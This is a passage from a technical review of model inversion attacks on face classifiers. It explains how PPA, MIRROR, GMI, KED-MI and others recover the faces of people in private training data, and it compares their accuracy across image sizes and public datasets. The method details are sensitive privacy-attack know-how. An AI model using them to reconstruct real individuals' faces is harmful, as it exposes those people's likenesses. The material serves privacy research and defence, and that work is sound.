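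Small generators may be unable to produce convincing large faces. GMI and KED-MI used a GAN architecture designed for 64-pixel images, and Struppek and colleagues had to add two upsampling blocks to its generator to produce 256-pixel images. If the generator is the main obstacle, both attacks should do worse on larger images even when the public data stay the same, and a better generator should help. VMI should be less affected because it already uses StyleGAN.

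A generator trained against one target could rely too much on that target's outputs for public images. When those images look unlike the private ones, the soft labels or pseudo-labels may be misleading. Struppek and colleagues suspect that KED-MI then favors images that fool the classifier. But training against the target helped KED-MI in the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier. PLG-MI's generators also work against more than one network. With FaceScrub as public data, a generator trained with VGG16 reached 81% against ResNet-152, compared with 68% for one trained with ResNet-152 itself. Both networks were trained on the same 1,000 people, so this doesn't show that a generator could be reused against a classifier of other people.

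GMI and KED-MI include a realism loss, which favors images that resemble the public data. This does little harm if the private images look similar, but it could work against the identity loss if they don't. The effect may be small because both attacks weight the identity loss 100 times as heavily. VMI's KL term also pulls samples towards the public distribution, and VMI's accuracy fell at $\gamma = 0.1$ even in the same-distribution setting. If the realism loss is a serious problem, removing it should help most when the prior gap is large.

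VMI has a different limitation because it needs a separate fit for each person, and larger generators and classifiers make each step of the fit slower. A lack of high-resolution VMI results could therefore reflect the compute the attack requires rather than a failure to recover faces.

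## Attacking high-resolution classifiers with a ready-made image generator

Plug & Play Attacks (PPA) use a downloaded generator that somebody else has trained, without adjusting it. They don't need a generator designed for 64-pixel faces or a new one for each set of targets. Struppek and colleagues used one generator trained on FFHQ to attack 13 classifiers of different designs, all trained on FaceScrub at 224 pixels. Attack accuracy ranged from 89.6% to 95.5%.

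PPA first picks promising starting faces, then adjusts each one to raise the target person's score, and finally discards the results that look unreliable.

### Choosing the starting faces

PPA usually uses StyleGAN2 as its generator. In StyleGAN2, a mapping network $f$ turns a random Gaussian vector $z$ into an intermediate latent vector $w = f(z)$, and a synthesis network $g$ turns $w$ into an image. PPA searches over $w$ because features are less entangled there than in $z$, so it can change one feature, such as hair color, with less effect on the others.

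PPA keeps the search small by feeding the same latent vector $w$ to every layer of the generator, whereas VMI uses a separate one for each layer.

The attacker draws 2,000 random vectors $z$ and converts them to $w$. A standard adjustment called truncation then moves each $w$ halfway towards the average $\bar{w}$:

$$w \leftarrow \bar{w} + 0.5\,(w - \bar{w})$$

This makes the faces cleaner but less varied. The attacker generates all 2,000 faces, crops and shrinks them to the classifier's input size, and averages the scores for each face and its mirror image. For each person, the 200 highest-scoring faces become the starting points. Struppek and colleagues drew 5,000 vectors for CelebA because its classifiers recognize more people.

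### Searching through image transformations

The attacker now adjusts each $w$ to solve

$$\min_w \; \mathcal{L}_P\big(o(\tau(g(w))),\, c\big)$$

where $\tau$ stands for a series of image transformations, $o$ for the target classifier's logits and $\mathcal{L}_P$ for the Poincaré loss explained below. The transformations are differentiable, so gradients can pass back through them to $w$.

Some of the transformations make the generated picture resemble the private images. For FFHQ, these are the central 800-pixel crop described earlier and the reduction to 224 pixels. The attack then cuts out a random square covering 90% to 100% of the picture and resizes it back to 224 pixels. The square changes at every step, so a face has to score well in many slightly different versions, as in PLG-MI.

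The search usually takes 50 steps, or 70 for CelebA classifiers. It uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. With PPA's settings, no entry of $w$ can move by more than the learning rate of 0.005 in one step, or 0.25 over 50 steps. This limits how far the search can move from the faces the generator normally produces, even though the loss contains no penalty for unrealistic images.

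### The Poincaré loss

The cross-entropy gradient for the target person's logit, $y_c - 1$, shrinks toward zero as the score $y_c$ rises. At a score of 0.5 it is $-0.5$, and at 0.99 it is $-0.01$, fifty times smaller. The gradients for the other people's logits are their scores, which add up to $1 - y_c$, so they shrink too.

PPA replaces cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry, in which space is curved. In the version used here, all points lie inside a ball of radius 1, and distances grow rapidly near its edge. The loss is

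$$\mathcal{L}_P = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v\rVert_2^2}{(1 - \lVert u\rVert_2^2)(1 - \lVert v\rVert_2^2)}\right), \qquad u = \frac{o}{\lVert o \rVert_1}$$

Here $u$ is the vector of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The vector $v$ has 0.9999 in the target person's position and zeros elsewhere, because a value of exactly 1 would put $v$ on the edge of the ball and make the denominator zero.

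The Poincaré loss doesn't use the softmax scores. Suppose the target's logit is 20 and the other 529 logits are each 1. The target's softmax score is 0.999997, and the cross-entropy gradient for its logit is about $-0.000003$. But the target's logit makes up only $20/549$, or 3.6%, of the sum of the logits, so the Poincaré loss is still far from its minimum. The Poincaré gradient for the same logit is about $-0.0035$, more than a thousand times larger.

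Struppek and colleagues compared the two losses on ten people from FaceScrub. The cross-entropy gradients shrank quickly as the scores rose, while the Poincaré gradients did not. In the case they illustrate, a poorly chosen starting face changed substantially under the Poincaré loss but kept most of its original features under cross-entropy, although both resulting faces scored high.

Fading gradients may not fully explain the difference. Adam rescales its updates, so a smaller gradient doesn't necessarily mean smaller steps. The two losses also push the logits in different directions. Struppek and colleagues tried larger learning rates with cross-entropy, which helped some searches that started from poor faces, but many others overshot and produced unrealistic images.

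Smith and colleagues later found settings that worked better than PPA's. They went back to cross-entropy but changed the target values, a method called negative label smoothing. With $C$ classes, the value for the target person becomes

$$q_c = 1.05 - \frac{0.05}{C}$$

and every other value becomes slightly negative. The gradient for the target's logit is $y_c - q_c$, which is about $-0.06$ at a score of 0.99 and never reaches zero. They also multiplied the initial learning rate by ten and reduced it during the search. Attack accuracy on an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub rose from 82.3% to 96.9%. Their variants changed the loss and the learning rate together, so the result doesn't show how PPA's own loss would perform with larger steps. It does show that the published version of PPA can miss much of what an attacker could extract.

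### Keeping the most stable results

After the search, nearly all 200 candidates have a high score for the target person, so the attacker needs another way to choose among them.

Struppek and colleagues assumed that a face with the right features would keep its score when cropped and stretched, while a misleading one would not. They based this on earlier work on membership inference, which had found that classifiers' predictions for their own training images are unusually stable under such changes. For each candidate, PPA computes

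$$s(w) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} T_c\big(\tau_i(g(w))\big)$$

where $T_c$ is the target classifier's score for person $c$ and each $\tau_i$ is a different random transformation. These transformations are stronger than the ones in the search. Each cuts out between 50% and 90% of the picture, with a width between 0.8 and 1.2 times its height, and resizes the result to 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker keeps the 50 candidates with the highest averages.

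Stronger transformations matter because the search has already adapted each face to mild cropping. Struppek and colleagues also tried ranking candidates by their stability under random noise or adversarial changes (small alterations designed to mislead a classifier), but neither worked better than cropping.

The selection uses only the target classifier, so a real attacker could do the same. However, a stable score still reflects only the classifier's response. A face's score could be stable because the face has one strong feature, such as a beard, that the classifier associates with the person.

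### Why PPA has no realism loss

The realism loss in GMI and KED-MI relies on the discriminator and favors faces that resemble the public images. PPA leaves out this loss so the search can move away from the public distribution, as far as the generator allows.

An, Tao and colleagues, in *MIRROR* (2022), also rejected the discriminator, but because they found that its scores were a poor measure of realism. A discriminator trained with StyleGAN on CelebA rated some blurry GMI reconstructions as more realistic than actual CelebA photographs. Their explanation is that by the end of training the generator's faces are so convincing that the discriminator focuses on tiny differences between them and real photographs, and never learns to recognize unnatural images in general.

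If the discriminator is merely uninformative, removing the penalty might change little, and An and colleagues saw little change when they removed it from GMI. In the component tests below, adding it to PPA weakened the attack considerably, which fits Struppek and colleagues' explanation better. Those tests used only FFHQ as public data, so they don't establish whether this effect grows with the prior gap.

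### PPA against three earlier attacks

Struppek and colleagues compared PPA with GMI, KED-MI and VMI on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. The generators were trained on public FFHQ portraits, cropped and reduced to 256 pixels. Each attack produced 50 images per person.

| Attack | Generator | Attack accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | FaceNet distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Enlarged version of its own GAN | 13.1% | 33.9% | 1.26 | 78 |
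| KED-MI | Enlarged version of its own GAN | 5.7% | 13.1% | 1.44 | 207 |
| VMI | StyleGAN2 | 61.6% | 72.6% | 0.95 | 63 |
| PPA | The same StyleGAN2 | 88.5% | 98.2% | 0.74 | 42 |

GMI and KED-MI were at a disadvantage because of their enlarged generators. Struppek and colleagues tried several learning rates and numbers of steps for KED-MI without improving it, but they didn't redesign its generator. *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (2024) enlarges the generators of GMI, KED-MI and PLG-MI in the same way, so its comparison has the same weakness.

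VMI and PPA used the same generator, so the 27-point difference between them comes from the attack procedure. The final selection may explain part of it. PPA produced 200 candidates per person and kept the best 50, whereas VMI's 50 images were evaluated without selection. In a separate test on another classifier, selection raised PPA's accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. The same gain here would account for half of the difference. An attacker could also apply this selection to VMI. Struppek and colleagues used VMI's faster Gaussian version instead of normalizing flows, though they expected flows to be only slightly better.

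PPA's accuracy also depended on the generator. Against the same ResNet-18, PPA reached 95.5% with the downloaded 1024-pixel StyleGAN2 and 88.5% with the 256-pixel one trained for this comparison.

PPA was also about seven times faster than VMI's Gaussian version. It needed about five minutes on one graphics card to produce 200 candidates for a person, or roughly 44 hours for all 530 people in FaceScrub.

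### Which components matter

Struppek and colleagues changed one part of PPA at a time to see what each contributes. They attacked a ResNeSt-101 (a ResNet variant) trained on FaceScrub and used FFHQ as public data throughout.

| Version of the attack | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full PPA | 93.95% | 0.72 |
| No random cropping during the search | 92.5% | 0.73 |
| Starting faces picked at random | 90.3% | 0.76 |
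| No final selection | 80.5% | 0.82 |
| Realism loss added | 79.4% | 0.81 |
| Cross-entropy instead of Poincaré loss | 76.0% | 0.89 |
| BigGAN instead of StyleGAN2 | 57.7% | 1.01 |

The largest drop came from replacing StyleGAN2 with BigGAN, another type of generator. Struppek and colleagues trained BigGAN on the same FFHQ portraits, reduced to 256 pixels, so the public data didn't change but the quality of the generated faces did. This supports the idea that weak generators are one reason older attacks do badly on large images. The drop can't all be attributed to BigGAN's architecture, however, because they spent little time tuning its training and expected more tuning to help.

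The cross-entropy result is the best of three learning rates, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. Smith and colleagues started at 0.05, above all three. The 18-point drop therefore measures the benefit of the Poincaré loss at modest learning rates and may not hold with a better-tuned search.

Adding the realism loss lowered accuracy by 14.5 points but slightly improved FID, from 46.3 to 45.6. The images as a set became a little more similar to the private photographs, but fewer of them showed the right person, which is another reason not to judge an attack by FID. The realism loss had a weight of 0.1 in this test, and smaller weights reduced accuracy less.

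Removing either random cropping or the choice of starting faces made little difference, possibly because other parts of the attack compensate. For example, the final selection can discard faces that went wrong because of a bad start or a lack of cropping. The test removed only one component at a time, so it can't show how much the components overlap.

### How MIRROR keeps faces realistic

Like PPA, MIRROR uses a downloaded StyleGAN, searches over $w$, and starts from faces that the target classifier already scores highly. It differs mainly in how it keeps the search within the range of normal faces.

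An and colleagues found that an unrestricted search over $w$ could reach regions where the generator produces distorted pictures. Limiting each entry of $w$ to its usual range didn't solve this, because the entries follow irregular distributions. The irregularity comes from the mapping network's last operation, a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Before this operation, the entries are roughly Gaussian.

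After every step, MIRROR reverses the leaky ReLU to get a vector $p$, clips each entry and converts the result back to $w$:

$$p_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(p_i,\; \mu_i - \sigma_i),\; \mu_i + \sigma_i\big)$$

The attacker estimates the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ from many random samples. Suppose an entry of $w$ is $-0.3$, with $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$. Reversing the leaky ReLU gives $-1.5$, clipping changes this to $-1$, and applying the leaky ReLU again gives $-0.2$.

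Clipping at one standard deviation would alter many entries even for an ordinary generated face, since about a third of values drawn from a Gaussian lie further than that from the mean. This should help keep faces realistic, but it could make unusual faces harder to find. In a user study, people preferred the results of the clipped search to those of an unclipped one 73% of the time.

The two attacks also differ in how they guard against misleading faces. PPA randomly crops the image, while MIRROR randomly switches off some of the target classifier's neurons during the search. An and colleagues designed the neuron step for cases where the classifier relies too heavily on a few simple features, which sometimes led to faces of the wrong gender.

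MIRROR chooses the final image by comparing the candidates' five highest-scoring identities. It finds the largest group of candidates that share at least two of these identities and returns the candidate in that group with the highest target score. This assumes that correct reconstructions resemble the same few other people, while wrong ones have less in common. On one VGG16 classifier, the random switching and this selection together reduced the feature distance measured by a second classifier from 65 to 56, though accuracy stayed about the same.

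MIRROR keeps the cross-entropy loss, and it can search for much longer than PPA. An and colleagues show runs of 20,000 steps, compared with PPA's 50 to 70. A search that long needs an explicit limit on how far a face can change, whereas PPA's few, small steps already restrict this.

An and colleagues used a generator trained on CelebA to test MIRROR on six face classifiers, three of which took 224-pixel images. In one user study, participants saw a reconstruction and had to pick the target from the most similar-looking people in the private dataset. They succeeded 89% of the time.

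PPA did much better than MIRROR in an independent comparison. *MIBench* tested both on a 224-pixel ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, with FFHQ as public data, and measured an attack accuracy of 91.3% for PPA and 34.8% for white-box MIRROR. The choice of loss probably explains only part of the gap, since PPA still reached 76% with cross-entropy in the component tests. The 34.8% probably understates what MIRROR can do with full access, because the benchmark's black-box version scored 61.1%, and an attacker with the weights could always run that version.

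### What PPA still assumes

PPA is a white-box attack, so the attacker needs the target classifier's weights. It also assumes the attacker can run the classifier as often as necessary. Even choosing the starting faces and the final images takes thousands of evaluations per person.

The attacker must know the classifier's domain and roughly how its private images look, including their size and how tightly they are cropped. PPA doesn't require a photograph or description of the target person.

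A suitable generator must also exist. For kinds of images less common than faces, the attacker may have to collect a large public dataset and train one.

Published accuracy for the same attack varies between studies. Struppek and colleagues measured 80.6% with PPA against a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, while Smith and colleagues measured 45.9% with nominally standard PPA against the same type of network. The later test covered 100 people instead of 1,000 and used 50 search steps instead of 70, and the classifiers were trained separately. Any of these differences might contribute to the gap.

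Using FFHQ also complicates experiments, though not attacks, because its portraits have no names attached and researchers can't easily check whether a target person appears in the generator's training data. Smith and colleagues state that FFHQ shares no identities with FaceScrub or CelebA. An and colleagues avoided FFHQ in their main tests for this reason, even though participants in their user study slightly preferred faces from the FFHQ generator.

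## The same attacks at 64 and at 224 pixels

An attack on a face classifier involves three image sizes: those of the private photographs, the classifier's input and the generator's output. In this literature, "high resolution" refers to the classifier's input. PPA's downloaded generator produces portraits of 1024 by 1024 pixels, but the classifiers PPA attacks take images of 224 by 224. The private photographs can be smaller still. CelebA's official aligned images measure only 218 by 178 pixels, so Struppek and colleagues made their own crops and resized them to 224 by 224. Enlarging a small crop adds pixels but no detail, so a 224-pixel classifier may have learned from photographs less sharp than its input size suggests.

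A sharp 1024-pixel reconstruction therefore doesn't mean that the classifier leaked 1024 pixels' worth of detail. With three color values per pixel, PPA's central crop of 800 by 800 pixels contains 1,920,000 numbers and the classifier's input 150,528. Shrinking the crop is a linear map, which we can write as $x = Ru$, where $u$ is the crop and $x$ the input. Any change $\delta$ to the crop with

$$R\delta = 0$$

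leaves the classifier's scores exactly as they were. At any one step of the search, such changes make up at least $1{,}920{,}000 - 150{,}528 = 1{,}769{,}472$ dimensions, or 92% of the total. Each input pixel covers a patch about 3.6 generated pixels wide, so the classifier has almost no influence on skin pores or single eyelashes. The generator adds them because the portraits in FFHQ have them.

### Why extra pixels matter less with a generator

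A 64-pixel color image contains $64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$ numbers. A 224-pixel one contains about 12 times as many, and an attacker who adjusts pixels directly has to find all of them. In the survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, which now covers work up to April 2026, Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) name high-dimensional color images as one reason the earliest inversion methods stopped working.

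Research on other attacks supports this concern about pixel searches. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares classifiers with inputs from 64 to 400 pixels and finds that the larger the input, the smaller the change needed to mislead the classifier. The pixel search described earlier fails in a similar way.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) studies gradient inversion, in which an attacker rebuilds images from the gradients participants share while jointly training a model. Doubling the width and height of the images weakened the attack more than doubling the number of images used to compute each gradient. This makes sense because the higher resolution quadruples the number of unknown pixels instead of doubling it.

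An attacker with a generator adjusts the latent vector instead of the pixels, and the vector need not get longer as the image gets larger. PPA searches 512 numbers whether the classifier takes 64-pixel or 224-pixel images. The 256-pixel versions of GMI and KED-MI that Struppek and colleagues tested had latent vectors of 100 and 150 numbers. VMI is a partial exception, since larger StyleGANs have more layers and so need more latent vectors.

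The generator also filters out more of the noise in a larger image. The estimate by Peng and colleagues of how much of a random gradient survives this filter, $\sqrt{k/d}$, falls as the number of pixel values $d$ grows. With $k = 512$ latent numbers, it gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{512}{12{,}288}} \approx 0.20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{512}{150{,}528}} \approx 0.06$$

for 64 and 224 pixels. Real gradients aren't random, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

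The generator still has to produce a convincing large face, so attacks with a strong generator should lose less at 224 pixels than attacks with a small one.

### Twelve attacks at both sizes

*MIBench* (2024, revised 2025) allows a rough test of this prediction. It was built partly because researchers had usually tested each attack only at the image size it was designed for. It tested the attacks at both sizes, with FFHQ as public data and all 530 people in FaceScrub as private data.

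The toolbox includes 12 attacks. Two of them, VMI and RLBMI (a black-box attack based on reinforcement learning), were too slow for the main comparison. The comparison still has 12 set-ups because MIRROR appears in two versions and LOMMA with two generators. IF-GMI, the attack from *A Closer Look at GAN Priors*, also searches the generator's intermediate layers. The small generators come in 64-pixel and 256-pixel versions, enlarged in the same way as in the PPA experiments.

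| Attack | Generator | Access | Accuracy, 64 px | Accuracy, 224 px | FID, 64 px | FID, 224 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Small | White-box | 15.3% | 7.3% | 92 | 120 |
| KED-MI | Small | White-box | 40.4% | 25.2% | 61 | 125 |
| LOMMA with GMI | Small | White-box | 55.7% | 73.5% | 62 | 111 |
| LOMMA with KED-MI | Small | White-box | 71.1% | 62.7% | 62 | 103 |
| PLG-MI | Small | White-box | 99.8% | 92.6% | 74 | 118 |
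| MIRROR | StyleGAN | White-box | 31.1% | 34.8% | 37 | 60 |
| PPA | StyleGAN2 | White-box | 84.4% | 91.3% | 31 | 46 |
| IF-GMI | StyleGAN2 | White-box | 79.7% | 81.5% | 33 | 48 |
| MIRROR | StyleGAN | Black-box | 52.6% | 61.1% | 54 | 92 |
| C2FMI | StyleGAN2 | Black-box | 26.3% | 41.4% | 43 | 47 |
| BREPMI | Small | Label-only | 35.4% | 34.2% | 75 | 105 |
| LOKT | Small | Label-only | 83.4% | 32.8% | 72 | 128 |

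Accuracy was higher at 224 pixels than at 64 in six set-ups and lower in the other six. All five set-ups with a StyleGAN improved, by 2 to 15 percentage points, while six of the seven with a small generator got worse. The changes for IF-GMI and BREPMI are no larger than the benchmark's error bars.

LOMMA with GMI is the exception among the small generators. It uses the same generator as GMI but reached 73.5% at 224 pixels, compared with GMI's 7.3%. The enlarged generator can evidently produce faces that the evaluation classifier assigns to the right person, but GMI's search rarely finds them. The improvement over 64 pixels is less certain, because the same attack reached only 57.7% against another 224-pixel classifier, a ResNeSt-101, which is close to its 64-pixel result.

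In a separate *MIBench* test at 224 pixels, PPA with the cross-entropy loss rose from 76.9% to 94.6% when the search also had to satisfy three surrogate networks, as in LOMMA. Surrogates may help more at this size than at 64 pixels, but there is no matching test at 64 pixels for comparison.

GMI was already weak at 64 pixels. With FFHQ as public data, it reached only 15.3% at that resolution in *MIBench*, so its 13% in the high-resolution comparison by Struppek and colleagues doesn't show that it failed to scale. PLG-MI, another attack designed for 64 pixels, scored slightly higher than PPA at 224 pixels.

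### Accuracy without realism

At 224 pixels, PLG-MI's images were far less realistic than PPA's, with an FID of 118 compared with 46. From 64 to 224 pixels, FID rose for all 12 set-ups, by an average of 45 for the small generators and 19 for the StyleGANs. This rise is hard to interpret because the private images also differ between the two sizes, so it is safer to compare attacks at the same size. At 224 pixels, FID was above 100 for every small generator and below 100 for every StyleGAN attack. Black-box MIRROR, whose search probably damaged the latent vectors, had the highest FID of the StyleGAN attacks.

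PLG-MI's reconstructions also became less varied. *MIBench* measures recall, which is how much of the variety in a person's private photographs the reconstructions cover. PLG-MI's recall fell from 0.30 at 64 pixels to 0.002 at 224, while PPA's fell from 0.50 to 0.32. These figures are rough because there were only a few reconstructions per person.

People noticed the difference in quality. In the benchmark's user study, 160 participants saw five private photographs of a person and chose the three most similar reconstructions. The study covered 60 people from FaceScrub, all at 224 pixels. Participants chose PPA's images 56% of the time, white-box MIRROR's 49%, IF-GMI's 42% and PLG-MI's 33%. No other attack reached 10%, not even LOMMA with GMI, which had an attack accuracy of 73.5%. Realism, as well as likeness, probably influenced these choices.

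LOKT had by far the largest drop in accuracy. Its access to only predicted labels can't fully explain the drop, because BREPMI has the same limited access and its accuracy barely changed. LOKT trains substitute classifiers on generated images and then attacks those classifiers. A poor generator could therefore give the substitutes bad training images and also limit the final reconstructions. *MIBench* doesn't test this explanation.

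### What changed besides the image size

The target classifier was an IR-152 at 64 pixels, with 98.2% accuracy on held-out photographs, and a standard ResNet-152 at 224 pixels, with 92.2%. In the benchmark, more accurate classifiers were usually easier to attack, so the attacks at 64 pixels probably had an advantage. This makes the improvements at 224 pixels more impressive, and image size may not explain all of the losses.

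The choice of network can matter more than the choice of resolution:

| Image size | Target classifier | PPA | PLG-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 px | IR-152 | 84.4% | 99.8% |
| 64 px | VGG-16 | 26.3% | 46.5% |
| 224 px | ResNet-152 | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| 224 px | ResNeSt-101 | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| 224 px | MaxViT | 52.2% | 32.2% |

PPA's accuracy would have seemed to more than triple at high resolution if the benchmark had compared VGG-16 at 64 pixels with ResNeSt-101 at 224, and to fall steeply if it had compared IR-152 with MaxViT.

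The evaluation classifiers also differed, with a ResNet-50 with 112-pixel inputs scoring the small reconstructions and an Inception-v3 with 299-pixel inputs scoring the large ones. Feature distances from the two networks are on different scales, so PPA's drop from 1,375 at 64 pixels to 168 at 224 doesn't mean that the larger images were closer to the private ones.

FaceNet distance uses the same network at both sizes, and it gives a less favorable result than accuracy. From 64 to 224 pixels, the distance to the nearest private photograph increased for 11 of the 12 set-ups. For PPA it rose from 0.66 to 0.77, even though attack accuracy improved. However, low-resolution faces might look closer to each other because they lack fine detail that could set them apart.

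The crops also changed. At 64 pixels, the developers kept the central 84% of each FaceScrub image's width, while at 224 they used the whole image. They cropped FFHQ more tightly at 64 pixels too. The 64-pixel classifier's images therefore showed less of each person's hair and head shape, in addition to having fewer pixels.

Finally, each attack produced only five reconstructions per person, compared with 50 in the main PPA experiments. Search length can also have a large effect. At 64 pixels, PPA with 20 candidates per person reached 43% after its usual 50 steps and 84% after 600. On one undefended 224-pixel classifier, Smith and colleagues' improved settings raised PPA's accuracy from 89.0% to 97.8%, a gain larger than the difference between PPA's accuracy at the two image sizes in *MIBench*.

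### A second comparison

*Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) also includes results at both sizes. It introduces Diff-MI, which replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The attacker trains this generator for a particular target classifier. The public images came from FFHQ, the private images came from CelebA, and the target was an IR-152 at both sizes.

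| Attack | Accuracy, 64 px | Accuracy, 224 px |
|---|---|---|
| PPA | 22.9% | 77.3% |
| Diff-MI | 94.7% | 91.4% |

From 64 to 224 pixels, Diff-MI's accuracy fell by three percentage points, while PPA's more than tripled. The paper attributes PPA's poor result at 64 pixels to its general-purpose generator, which isn't adapted to the target. But PPA didn't adapt its generator at 224 pixels either, so this can't be the whole reason. The search at 64 pixels may also have been too short, since extra steps helped PPA a lot at that resolution in *MIBench*.

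Using the same type of target network at both sizes makes the results easier to compare, but the crops and evaluation classifiers still differ. The number of people and reconstructions also differs. The test at 64 pixels covered 300 people with five reconstructions each, while the one at 224 covered 100 people with 50 each.

Diff-MI also avoids some of the difficulty of generating large images. At 224 pixels, it compresses 256-pixel images into a 64 by 64 grid of features and runs the diffusion model on that grid. The small loss in accuracy therefore doesn't show how well a diffusion model that works directly on pixels would perform at this resolution.

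### Changing the image size for one classifier

Struppek and colleagues ran a more controlled test of a narrower question. They kept the generator and a ResNeSt-101 trained on 224-pixel FaceScrub images fixed, and changed only the size to which PPA resized its images during the attack. They could do this because the network accepts images of different sizes.

| Size of the resized image | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance | FID |
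|---|---|---|---|
| 168 px | 81.0% | 0.81 | 46.0 |
| 224 px (standard) | 93.95% | 0.72 | 46.3 |
| 299 px | 88.7% | 0.75 | 48.8 |

The researchers suspect that the 168-pixel images did worst because they lack detail. The 299-pixel images gave the classifier more detail than usual, so the drop there is probably due to scale. If the pupils are 70 pixels apart in the training photographs, they are about 93 pixels apart at 299 and 53 at 168, so the faces are an unfamiliar size for the classifier in both cases.

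The two changes are almost equal in proportion, since 299 is about a third larger than 224 and 224 is a third larger than 168. If a mismatch in scale does equal harm in both directions, which is untested, it accounts for about 5 of the 13 percentage points lost at 168 pixels, and the missing detail accounts for about 8. A much larger mismatch can make the attack fail completely. One of the misleading faces described earlier came from a search that gave a 224-pixel classifier images of 800 by 800 pixels.

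An attacker should therefore match the classifier's usual input size, which is easy with white-box access. The test doesn't show whether a classifier trained on 224-pixel images leaks more than one trained on 64-pixel images, because the classifier stayed the same.

### The missing test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary resolution alone, and face classifiers with inputs above 224 pixels appear to be untested. Recent work has moved towards other kinds of target. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) attacks models that answer questions about pictures, using a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. The researchers fine-tuned four such models on FaceScrub, and human judges accepted 53% to 57% of the reconstructions as the right person. The generator approach therefore also works on much larger models, but the experiments compare losses and models rather than image sizes.

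A cleaner experiment would train the same network on the same crops at several sizes, choose versions with similar test accuracy, and score all reconstructions with one evaluation classifier. It would run each search until more steps no longer helped. It could also train a classifier on photographs shrunk to 64 pixels and then enlarged to 224. Comparing this classifier with the 64-pixel one would show the effect of input size alone, and comparing it with the ordinary 224-pixel one would show the effect of the extra detail.

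## How much accuracy is lost as public and private images diverge

Attacks on 64-pixel CelebA classifiers lose 10 to 31 percentage points of attack accuracy when the public images come from FFHQ instead of from other people in CelebA. Ho and colleagues measured this for three attacks, using the same private images and target classifiers in both cases.

| Attack | Target classifier | Public CelebA | Public FFHQ | Loss in points |
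|---|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI | IR-152 | 79.3% | 52.2% | 27.1 |
| KED-MI | VGG16 | 73.1% | 42.5% | 30.7 |
| LOMMA | IR-152 | 90.4% | 77.7% | 12.7 |
| LOMMA | VGG16 | 90.1% | 63.1% | 27.1 |
| PLG-MI | VGG16 | 98.7% | 88.7% | 10.1 |

The loss depends on the classifier as well as the attack. LOMMA's accuracy started at 90% against both networks but fell twice as much against VGG16. PLG-MI's loss looks mild partly because its accuracy started close to 100%. Its failures rose almost ninefold, from 1.3% of reconstructions to 11.3%, while KED-MI's failures against IR-152 slightly more than doubled.

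KED-MI loses a similar amount of accuracy in other experiments. Chen and colleagues saw its accuracy against VGG16 fall from 72% to 36%, and Nguyen and colleagues saw it fall from 74% to 41%. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (PLG-MI) reports a fall from 63% to 34%. Across these results and the one in the table, the loss ranges from 29 to 36 percentage points.

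The PLG-MI paper's results against ResNet-152 probably contain a copying error. They seem to show no loss, since PLG-MI's accuracy is 100% with either public dataset. But its feature distance and FID are also identical to the last decimal for the two datasets, as are all of KED-MI's results against that network.

### Other photograph collections

FaceScrub is a worse source of public images than FFHQ for attacking CelebA classifiers. The PLG-MI paper tested all three public datasets against a VGG16:

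| Attack | Public CelebA | Public FFHQ | Public FaceScrub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| KED-MI | 63% | 34% | 5% |
| PLG-MI | 97% | 89% | 55% |

Chen and colleagues found the same order, with 13% for KED-MI and 3% for GMI when the public images came from FaceScrub. The reason is unclear. The PLG-MI paper suggests that FaceScrub differs more from CelebA because its images come from all over the internet, but the two datasets are unusually close by FID. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to poor image quality, which fits the FID better.

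FaceScrub may also show too few people. It has 530, while the CelebA classifier recognizes 1,000 and the public part of CelebA includes about 9,000 others. PLG-MI selects public faces that resemble each target, and a smaller group of people contains fewer good matches. The number of images can't explain the difference between FFHQ and FaceScrub for PLG-MI, because the attack selected 30,000 images from each.

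Zhang and colleagues tested GMI with PubFig83, which has 13,600 images of only 83 people, many of them in sunglasses. Their results make it possible to compare PubFig83 with a CelebA set that is almost as narrow:

| Public images | VGG16 | LeNet | face.evoLve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 1,000 people | 78% | 81% | 77% |
| CelebA, 100 people | 72% | 75% | 70% |
| PubFig83, aligned and cropped | 67% | 66% | 70% |
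| PubFig83, unprocessed | 48% | 52% | 56% |

The attack was 21 to 30 percentage points less accurate with unprocessed PubFig83 images than with the full CelebA set. After the PubFig83 images were aligned and cropped, it was only 0 to 9 points less accurate than with the 100-person CelebA set, so most of the original loss seems to come from framing and the small number of people in PubFig83. The attacker in this test probably had a partly masked photograph of each target, so the losses could be larger without one.

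### From photographs to paintings at 224 pixels

At high resolution, the main comparison is between FFHQ and MetFaces. Struppek and colleagues ran PPA with both generators against the same 224-pixel classifiers:

| Private data | Target classifier | Public FFHQ | Public MetFaces | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 92.7% | 73.1% | 19.7 |
| FaceScrub | DenseNet-169 | 95.3% | 79.8% | 15.5 |
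| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 39.6% | 41.0 |
| CelebA | DenseNet-169 | 73.1% | 30.9% | 42.2 |

The loss isn't specific to PPA. Ho and colleagues measured a fall from 95.9% to 72.5% for IF-GMI against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub.

Switching to MetFaces lowers accuracy at least twice as much on CelebA as on FaceScrub, even though MetFaces is slightly closer to CelebA than to FaceScrub by FID. The classification tasks may explain part of this. The CelebA classifiers distinguish 1,000 people instead of 530 and were trained on an average of 27 photographs per person instead of 64. A rough likeness may be enough to single out one person among 530 but not among 1,000.

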